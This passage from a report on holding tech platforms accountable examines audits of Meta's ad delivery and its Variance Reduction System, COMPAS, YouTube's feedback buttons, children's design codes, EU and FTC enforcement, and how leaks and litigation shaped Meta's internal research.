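A later audit by Sapiezynski and others examined one of the tools that Facebook changed after the 2019 settlement. "Lookalike" audiences had let advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced them with "Special Ad Audiences", but the auditors found that the demographic bias persisted.

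#### The settlement and the new system

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case page, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to correct racial and other disparities in ad delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

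Meta's new Variance Reduction System (VRS) began working on American housing advertisements on 9 January 2023, the company announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The launch came more than six years after ProPublica's first test and almost four years after Ali and colleagues' paper. In October 2023 Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

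While an advertisement is running, VRS compares the people who have seen it with everyone who could have seen it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to make the two groups more alike in gender and race. Meta knows users' genders from what they report, and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. "Variance" means the share of impressions, or individual showings, that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but men get 40% of an advertisement's impressions and women 60%, the variance is half of (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

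For the first reporting period, the settlement required Meta to keep the variance within 10% for gender on 82.6% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and within 10% for race on 72.2% of them. Meta reached 89.7% for gender and 77.2% for race, according to the first report by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed its compliance. The targets later rose to 91.7% for gender and 81% for race, and Guidehouse verified that Meta was still complying from May to August 2024.

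Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly in that first report, but the match offers limited reassurance because Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the data it used to repeat the calculation. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal systems and ran no test advertisements.

#### What an independent test found

Meta requires real housing advertisements to go through its Variance Reduction System, so Imana and colleagues couldn't run one without it for comparison. They instead took advertisements for things such as golf, a hair product and insurance, and ran each one twice, once labelled as housing and once not. Of the 36 pairs, half measured race and half measured gender.

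Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's true target, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements that had gone through VRS, which would tend to make VRS look accurate. Even so, the large change in racial variance is good evidence that VRS did what the settlement required.

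But with VRS on, an advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less than before. This is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by giving the better-off group less and the worse-off group no more.

The settlement permits this, and it leaves other gaps. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of the evaluation for lawyers and enforcement agencies, gives the example of an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. The settlement's measure treats this as perfectly equal. The targets also count a small advertisement the same as a huge one. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for almost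 79% of impressions. Meta could in theory leave the largest 19% of housing advertisements uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race, though Imana and colleagues did not find that it had.

Their most informative result concerns job and credit advertisements, which Meta had added to VRS voluntarily. The audience for the same hair-product advertisement was 60% to 65% Black without VRS, 55% to 60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and about 43% to 44% Black when they labelled it as housing. So VRS corrected much less where no court had set a target, though this result comes from only one advertisement and three audiences.

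Levelling down may also be avoidable. When the researchers split an advertiser's budget into separate campaigns for each group, the ads reached more people in every group than they did with VRS, at a lower cost. Meta would have to do this for housing advertisers, because it no longer lets them target by race or gender.

#### What caused the change, and whether it lasted

The settlement clearly led Meta to introduce VRS. Search Engine Land's *HUD settlement changes the way Meta delivers housing ads* quotes Meta as saying it was acting "in part to address feedback" from civil rights groups, policymakers and regulators. Meta's rules had long forbidden advertisers to discriminate, and its *Discriminatory Practices* policy still does, but an advertiser can obey that rule completely and still get a skewed audience.

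Google is a rough comparison because no settlement like Meta's covers its advertising. Researchers have known about skewed ad delivery on Google since 2013, when Latanya Sweeney found that it was more likely to show advertisements for arrest records alongside names associated with Black people. Corpus and Koenecke describe VRS as the one exception to platforms' general failure to correct such skew. Working with a state agency that wanted an even split between men and women, they found that in 2024 Google consistently showed advertisements about help for small businesses to more men. The agency had to correct this itself by splitting its budget.

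It is less clear how much the audits contributed to the settlement. ProPublica's test very probably prompted the official interest in Facebook's housing advertisements. It is harder to credit the delivery experiments with the settlement, because the housing department had already accused Facebook's delivery system of discriminating in its late March 2019 charge, a few days before Ali and colleagues' paper appeared publicly. Their method may have mattered more afterwards, as a way to check what Meta had built.

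Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department, and it is not known whether Meta has kept the system running since. In July 2026 Meta's announcement of VRS still carried no notice that the system had ended, but this is weak evidence because the page may simply not have been updated. The weaker results for job and credit advertisements are a reason to doubt that Meta would keep up the same level of correction without a legal target. An outside audit could check this fairly cheaply, since the 36 pairs of advertisements that Imana and colleagues ran had a budget of $20 per advertisement, or $1,440 in all.

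### Audits that changed little

In 2016 ProPublica also audited COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for American courts on how likely they are to commit another crime. ProPublica's reporters used public records to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among people who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

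The vendor, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. It argued that a score was fair if it meant the same thing for everyone, and that similar shares of Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend. Both sides were right about the numbers, as an invented example can show. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

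| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

The program is fair by Northpointe's standard, but an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. ProPublica's audit started an important academic debate but gave Northpointe no fix that would satisfy everyone, and the company, later renamed Equivant, kept selling COMPAS.

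The clearest practical response came from Wisconsin's Supreme Court. In July 2016, less than two months after the article, it upheld a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing but required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about how the program classified minority offenders. This changed a customer's written policy but not the software.

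Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had no more success with YouTube. In 2022 it published a test of the buttons that are supposed to stop unwanted recommendations. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When they clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos. The most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

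YouTube replied that it did not intend the buttons to block whole topics, since this could create echo chambers. It also said the study did not reflect how its systems worked, and it announced no change in response. YouTube's point about topics is reasonable, but a user who clicks "Not interested" presumably expects the button to do more than the study found it did.

### Why some audits got a response

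With so few cases, the table can only suggest a pattern.

| Audit | Cheap fix available | Several rivals named | Law already in force | First substantial product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Yes | No | Within seven months |
| ProPublica on ad targeting | Yes | No | Yes | Two and a half years or more |
| Ali and colleagues on ad delivery | No | No | Yes | Almost four years |
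| ProPublica on COMPAS | No | No | Disputed | None known |
| Mozilla on YouTube | Unclear | No | No | None known |

Companies seem more likely to make a cheap fix when it also improves the product. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could train their software on more varied faces, which gave customers a more accurate product. Facebook's delivery system skews audiences because it selects the people most likely to click, so correcting the skew works against what advertisers pay for. YouTube could easily make its "Not interested" button more effective, but it might then have fewer recommendations that keep people watching.

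It is hard to judge whether naming several rivals in an audit helps, because of these audits only Gender Shades did it. The approach makes sense where customers can easily switch, as developers buying a face-analysis service can, and comparisons of AI agents now rely on similar pressure. It would have put less pressure on the maker of COMPAS, because the defendants harmed by the software's mistakes don't choose it.

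All five audits used a repeatable measure, so having one does not explain why some succeeded and others failed. The measures were more useful after the companies had responded, when they could be repeated to check what had changed. ProPublica's second round of advertisements showed that Facebook had not kept its promise, and the August 2018 retest showed that Microsoft had nearly closed its gap while IBM had closed only half of its own. Without those retests, the companies' announcements would have been the final account of what had changed.

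The law was slow, but nothing else in the table led a company to make an expensive change against its commercial interest. It also set the terms of that change. Meta corrected the impressions that the settlement required it to count, and fewer people saw the advertisements.

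## Regulators' findings, fines and design rules

The settlement that made Meta correct the audiences for its housing advertisements carried a very small civil penalty, but the conduct it required cost the company more. Public bodies have four main ways to make a technology company pay or change its conduct, and their results have differed a good deal.

A fine punishes a past breach and leaves the company to decide what to do next. An order specifies what the company must do from then on. A binding commitment has similar force, but the company offers the terms itself, usually to end an investigation before the regulator rules on whether it broke the law. A design rule applies to every service of a certain kind. It takes effect without a leak, an audit or proof that a particular product did harm, but somebody still has to check that companies follow it.

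### Britain's children's code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code sets design rules for online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued the code, which took full effect in September 2021. A child's settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting. Profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do, must also be off by default.

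Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes to children's privacy and safety that the companies had announced between 2017 and early 2024. He found 128 and sorted them into four types (Wood, 2024, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*).

| Type | Example | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Default | New teenage accounts start as private | 63 |
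| Tool | Parental controls | 37 |
| Information | Screen-time reminders | 21 |
| Support | Ways to report a problem | 7 |

The companies announced 42 of the changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Of those, 25 were new defaults, compared with 12 in the previous four years combined. Most came in the summer or early autumn, shortly before the code took full effect. Instagram's switch to private accounts for young teenagers, for example, came that July.

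It is harder to say how many of the 128 changes regulation caused, and Wood gave no figure. Only five announcements mentioned a law. Four cited the EU's Digital Services Act, one cited the EU's rules on audiovisual media, and none cited the British code. For the rest, Wood relied on timing and on how closely each change matched the rules. He concluded that regulation was driving "significant numbers" of changes. Two years later, LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) said he had found that regulation "had driven 128" changes, which is more than his evidence supports.

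For 2021 that evidence is still fairly good. Meta, Google and TikTok all announced more changes that year than in any other, which suggests a common cause, and most of the new defaults came before the Wall Street Journal published Frances Haugen's documents. The companies' silence about the code is only weak evidence against its influence because, as Wood points out, a company that praises a regulation may encourage more of it. But the companies were under other pressure too, as American campaigners and attorneys general were already attacking the plan for Instagram Kids that spring. Bad publicity can produce similar changes without any new rule. In April 2024 Snap turned off by default a feature that ranked paying users by how close they were to each friend, after criticism that it was making children anxious.

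The bigger weakness is that Wood had to rely on what companies chose to announce. He asked 50 of them what they had changed and why, and the eight that replied gave limited information. His team also heard of changes, some of them major, that companies had never made public, so the count is incomplete. The count also treats a small adjustment the same as a redesign, and Meta's total of 61 may partly reflect how much it publicises its work. Wood did not measure whether children were safer, which he said would need further research.

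### Settings that few people use

One objection to such rules is that they mostly produce settings hardly anyone uses. Fewer than 10% of teenagers used Instagram's parental supervision in early 2024, which supports this objection. The Washington Post's sources inside Meta said that fewer than 10% of the parents involved had adjusted any settings, which works out to fewer than one teenager in a hundred with a parent who had done so.

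Somewhat more people use other controls. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that 26% of social media and video users aged 16 and over had used content controls at least once, as Wood reports. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. All four companies now offer one, but the law does not require them to make it the default, and Wood could find no data on how many people had chosen it.

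The objection is much weaker against defaults, which were almost half of the changes in Wood's first count. A default protects people who do nothing, and some evidence suggests that few users change one. Wood's second report, covering 2024 to 2026, recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms. At the four large companies, however, tools had overtaken defaults as the most common kind of change. Only five platforms answered his request for information this time, and several large ones said they lacked the resources, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*.

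Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the four companies had already built most of their defaults and moved on to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify. If so, the shift does not mean that they removed the earlier protections. She also criticises a provision of Britain's Online Safety Act under which a company that follows Ofcom's codes has met its legal duty. Such a company has little legal reason to do more, even if children are still being harmed.

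Default settings for children also fail when a service classifies a child as an adult. By 2026, 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one method of checking age. But in a survey by Internet Matters, which Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children said the checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their children get round the checks.

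### TikTok Lite

Regulators got their quickest result when TikTok gave up a feature only weeks old. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that uses less data, in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching and liking videos, then exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. TikTok had not done so for its TikTok Lite rewards programme, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act against these platforms. It could object to the missing assessment without first showing that the rewards had made anyone addicted.

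The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April. Two days later, TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU before the Commission had ordered it to, according to Decision Marketing's *TikTok waves white flag over 'addictive' Lite Rewards*. On 5 August, the European Commission (2024) made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal. If TikTok breaks either commitment, it automatically breaches the act and could be fined. The company did not admit breaking the law, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe*.

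The proceedings almost certainly caused TikTok to withdraw the rewards scheme, since a company doesn't normally launch one intending to suspend it within weeks. TikTok gave up little, because the rewards had reached only two EU countries and the company kept the app and its main feed. Meta likewise gave up little when it paused Instagram Kids, although no regulator could hold it to that decision.

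Companies propose the terms of their own commitments, so the commitments may require little of them. In 2026 Meta, Roblox and Snap promised to tell Ofcom when they updated their risk assessments. Snap also promised effective age checks, which would be a product change. The 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* called children's exposure to harmful content and design "stubbornly unchanged".

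### YouTube's order on children's privacy

YouTube gave up much more, and researchers have measured some of the consequences. In 2018 a coalition of advocacy groups accused YouTube's owner, Google, of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and asked the FTC to investigate the site, according to Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*. The law bars online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting their personal information without a parent's verified consent. Since 2013 that information has included the identifiers, such as numbers stored in cookies, that advertisers use to track a device across sites.

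Google said YouTube was for people aged 13 and over, but its sales staff had told toy brands in a presentation that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels", Inside Privacy reports. The FTC quoted the presentation in its complaint as evidence that Google knew YouTube reached children.

On 4 September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. It also accepted an order to set up a system for labelling children's videos and to stop collecting personal information from people who watched them. According to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, some of these terms went beyond what the law required. FTC officials said that at trial they would have had to prove Google knew each channel was aimed at children, so a trial might have achieved less.

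Less than four months later, on 1 January 2020, YouTube began requiring creators to say whether their videos were made for children, and its software looked for any they had missed. On videos labelled as made for children, YouTube turned off personalised advertising, comments, notifications and the option to save a video to a playlist. It did this worldwide, although the FTC is an American regulator. The order is by far the most likely cause, since YouTube had no commercial reason to make some of its most popular videos less profitable.

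#### What happened to children's videos

In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared how children's channels changed after the new rules with how other channels changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between their changes is the effect of the settlement.

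The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels released 18% fewer videos and that their views fell by 20%. The share of their material that was original, rather than reused in compilations and the like, fell by 9%. They also wrote their own captions for 28% fewer videos, relying more on YouTube's automatic captions, which are less accurate. Viewers' ratings fell by 9%.

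Small channels lost the most views. In the 2024 version, the smallest quarter of children's channels lost 35.6%, while the largest quarter saw no significant change. Without personal data, YouTube was less able to match a child with an obscure video and probably recommended popular ones more often. Lower advertising income probably contributed too, since some creators who had tried turning off personalised advertisements had seen their advertising prices fall by 60% to 90%. The study can't separate the two causes because YouTube stopped personalising recommendations and advertisements on the same day.

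Kircher and Foerderer found a similar fall in output among 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, they found that less popular channels gained subscribers. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because Kircher and Foerderer left out channels that closed.

This does not prove that children were worse off. Johnson and colleagues did not estimate the value of the privacy children gained, and watching fewer videos may be good for some of them. However, educational videos declined about as much as the rest, and children who couldn't find something they liked may have moved to other apps. Some of these side effects are also a sign that YouTube complied. Earlier research found that the EU's general privacy law did not reduce what websites published, but Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because many websites barely obeyed it.

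The effect on privacy is less well documented. YouTube depended on creators to label their videos, and Disney later paid $10 million over FTC allegations that it had mislabelled some of its own, according to Mondaq. The complaint described at least 12 targeted advertising campaigns that appeared more than 350,000 times on mislabelled videos, even though those videos' channels were marked as made for children, PPC Land reports. That is a small number for YouTube, but it covers only one company, a large one with many lawyers. Nobody has published a count of how many children YouTube tracked before and after the change.

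### The EU and the endless feed

In its most ambitious cases, the Commission is challenging the design of the main feeds at TikTok and Meta. It opened them in February and May 2024, around the time of the Lite case, but they have moved much more slowly than that case. The Meta case took 785 days to reach a preliminary finding on addictive design. In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision.

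The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said that constant new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". It accused TikTok of ignoring warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night. TikTok already had a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, but the Commission considered it ineffective because the warning was "easy to dismiss" (Euronews, 2026).

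The European Commission reached much the same view of Meta on 10 July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It said teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time limits and that parental controls took skill and effort to use. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations depend less on engagement. Less than seven weeks later, Meta accepted firmer limits in its settlement with the American states, but these do not cover European teenagers.

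TikTok has faced two more preliminary findings since February, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). The first, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The second, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos about sadness or weight loss leads TikTok to show more and more of them. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. The Commission judged TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective, and Mozilla had reached a similar conclusion about YouTube's.

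Companies can do part of this without abandoning personalised feeds. In November 2023 Google said that, for teenagers, YouTube would limit repeated recommendations of videos on certain topics, such as those idealising particular body weights. It would be a far larger change to stop using viewing time to decide what to recommend.

TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate". Some lawyers also have doubts. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as "contestable". The act requires companies to assess risks and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It does not mention infinite scroll, so the Commission has to show that weaker measures would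 not be enough, and a company can dispute that in court for years.

The November finding came well after Amnesty International's study of TikTok's rabbit holes, which was published in November 2023. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the finding closely echoes the study. It is hard to judge how much Amnesty contributed, because the Commission could also demand the companies' internal documents, and did so in the addictive-design cases. Dittmer wants binding design rules for the whole industry. The Commission would then not have to prove the same point against each platform in turn, but the EU would first have to agree on what to ban.

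When the Commission announced the November finding, it had not yet issued a final decision in its case against TikTok or on Meta's addictive design. Neither company has to change its feed until the Commission issues a final decision in that company's case.

### Do fines work without conduct terms?

Critics of regulators often say that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. The cases described so far give that claim some support.

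| Case | Money | Conduct required | Product change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO and TikTok, 2023 | £12.7 million | None | No new age checks announced by early 2024 |
| New Mexico jury and Meta, March 2026 | $375 million | None | None from the verdict itself |
| TikTok Lite, 2024 | None | Withdraw the rewards | Rewards withdrawn |
| Meta's housing advertisements, 2022 | $115,054 | Correct who sees them | New delivery system |
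| YouTube, 2019 | $170 million | Label children's videos and stop collecting data | Personalisation turned off |

The ICO fined TikTok for using the data of children under 13, after estimating that up to 1.4 million of them in the UK had used the app in 2020. Age checks would have been the obvious remedy, but the four announcements about them that Wood found in his first study all came from Google or Meta. TikTok may have made changes without announcing them, and it was still appealing against the fine when Wood wrote.

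Two cases of financial penalties without orders are too few to show whether penalties alone change what companies do. The comparison with orders is also a little unfair. An order specifies the required changes, so its effects are easy to find, while a company that quietly drops a practice to avoid a second fine leaves little evidence. The New Mexico penalty may also have worked indirectly, by making Meta more willing to settle with the other states.

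The prospect of a fine gives companies a reason to obey orders and keep commitments. Under the Digital Services Act, a fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion. But LSE reports that Wood's second study found no evidence yet that the increase in enforcement during 2026 was changing companies' broader strategy.

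A fine with no conditions also has an advantage, because a regulator may choose the wrong remedy and an order can then hold the company to it for years. Small YouTube channels for children lost viewers under terms that some of their owners had warned the FTC about. A company that is only fined can look for a better solution, but it has a reason to do so only if the fine exceeds what the practice earns. The $170 million fine was about nine hours of 2019 revenue for Google's parent company.

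## When disclosure leads companies to study and share less

The FTC used Google's own sales presentation in its case against YouTube, and many of the cases against Meta drew on the company's internal research. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to do such research. If companies act on that conclusion, each successful disclosure will make evidence for later ones harder to find.

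### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Internal research can get out, through a leak or through discovery.
2. Once it is out, proof that the company knew about a harm costs it more than the harm alone would have.
3. A company that never looked has no such proof, so it pays less.
4. Disclosure therefore gives companies a reason to stop looking.

Haugen's leak and the lawsuits after it show that internal research can become public. There is also good evidence that proof a company knew about a harm is damaging to it. The Wall Street Journal's most famous headline about the leak began "Facebook Knows", and lawyers look for similar proof. *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by school districts suing Meta, quotes a chat in which two of the company's researchers called Instagram "a drug" and themselves "basically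 pushers". Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that jurors in New Mexico watched a lawyer confront Zuckerberg with messages about "problematic" use going back to 2008. Some laws also make knowledge part of the offence. COPPA, the American children's privacy law, covers a service for general audiences only if the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data.

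It is less certain that companies save money by not knowing, and even if they do, they have other reasons to do research. Suppose a study would be worth $2 million to a company in product improvements, but there is a 10% chance that the results get out and add $50 million to a penalty. The expected legal cost is $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would cancel the study. It would go ahead if the study were worth $6 million, or if showing the results to fewer people cut the chance of exposure to 3%. Companies would therefore probably keep research that helps sell the product, restrict who sees it, and drop research that only documents harm. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that publish faults they find in their own models.

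### Zuckerberg's email

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Journal's article on teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether Meta should "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email in discovery, and it became public in February 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of The Verge's article, quotes the email at length.

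Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand", while Twitter and Snap perhaps lacked the resources for such research. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, and he believed it got more criticism as a result. He thought Meta deserved praise for studying these problems, but the media used its research to argue that it wasn't doing enough.

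At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to problems that showed a clear correlation with use of Meta's products. That test is partly circular, because it takes research to find out whether there is a correlation. David Ginsberg said the work was important for making a good product, whatever its value to society.

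Guy Rosen, who led the company's safety work, then set out options ranging from the mild step of centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive subjects, so that Meta could control access to their work, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce this after Adam Mosseri's Senate testimony that December, but Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and make it look as though he had been hiding something. Meta announced it before the hearing.

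The email is unusually direct evidence that a disclosure made a chief executive consider doing less research, but weaker evidence that Meta did less. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as asking whether to stop researching mental health harms. The quoted passages are less definite, and the executives chose tighter control rather than the most drastic cut.

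Zuckerberg's examples also don't show that companies fare better when they avoid studying harm. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple does not run a social network, so it had less to study or be held responsible for. YouTube is a closer comparison, and in March 2026 the Los Angeles jury held it liable alongside Meta.

### The virtual reality researchers

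In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers sent Congress, the SEC and the FTC a disclosure describing what happened after the reorganisation, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), the group representing them. The disclosure covered several products, particularly Meta's virtual reality headsets. Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day.

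Former researcher Jason Sattizahn says that, starting with Haugen's disclosures, researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). In written answers to senators, Sattizahn adds that lawyers called some studies too "risky" and edited the results in almost every report Sattizahn published after the disclosures (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

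A letter to Zuckerberg from a group of senators, released by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), describes more of what was disclosed. Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image, the subject of the best-known leaked slide. Meta's lawyers reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" as one reason for refusing studies, including a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform. Some researchers used another source, the reviews on Meta's headset app store, where people had complained about underage users and sexual violence.

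Sattizahn did measure some harm. In a survey after the move to the virtual reality division in early 2022, 44% of headset users reported a harmful experience in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Sattizahn says Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from the research and insisted that reports present the problems as common to the whole industry.

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in which a teenager said strangers regularly made sexual advances to a sibling under 10 in virtual reality. According to PBS News' *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the specific allegations.

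#### Meta's reply

Meta called the disclosure "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies. Meta also said that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn answered that the researchers had not interviewed the younger child or recorded anything that could identify them, and that the mother had consented.

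Meta also said, in a passage that Savage (2025) quotes, that lawyers had long worked with its research teams. The same passage refers to "changes instituted after Haugen's disclosures", so the dispute is over why Meta made the changes.

The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta did not simply stop doing research, and the 44% survey is further evidence because it came after the leak. But the number of studies does not show which questions researchers had to leave out. The best check would be to compare the original research proposals, which the senators requested from Meta, with the versions lawyers approved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* reports that in July 2026 the committee also received an allegation that Meta had recently dismissed two of the anonymous whistleblowers.

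### The lawyers' advice in court

Judges have seen some of the advice that Meta's lawyers gave. Conversations between a client and a lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged, meaning that the other side in a lawsuit can't obtain them. The privilege doesn't apply if the client sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud or, in some courts, other serious misconduct.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied that exception to four Meta documents in a case brought by the District of Columbia. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she noted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their work. Two documents relayed advice to cut material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. A third described efforts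 to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.

Williams found only probable cause, not that Meta had committed misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions". Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta also said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". The second statement could be true even if lawyers stopped researchers from making some findings.

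Other rulings have gone both ways. In July 2026 Washington's appeals court left the order in place because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. That is a much lower standard than finding the order correct. In the federal lawsuits, a judge refused in January to apply the exception to some documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Magistrate Judge Peter Kang also rejected it in May, but ordered Meta to hand over the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers wanted to alter, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

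Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach during the August trial. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she said a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged. Even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a witness could describe what the report contained before the change. But she doubted that Sattizahn's virtual reality research was relevant to a case about social media, and Meta settled five days later.

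Her approach would let a court see a report both before and after lawyers edited it, so editing it would be less useful. But companies might also become more eager to prevent the study altogether, since a court can't order them to produce a study that doesn't exist.

The documents also suggest that Haugen's 2021 leak was not the only reason Meta's lawyers worried about research. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending the federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Those lawsuits were a more immediate reason for concern, though the leak contributed indirectly by prompting many of them.

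### Project Mercury

Project Mercury suggests that Meta was already reluctant to investigate harm before Haugen's leak, so leaks may not be what discourages such research. In that project, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

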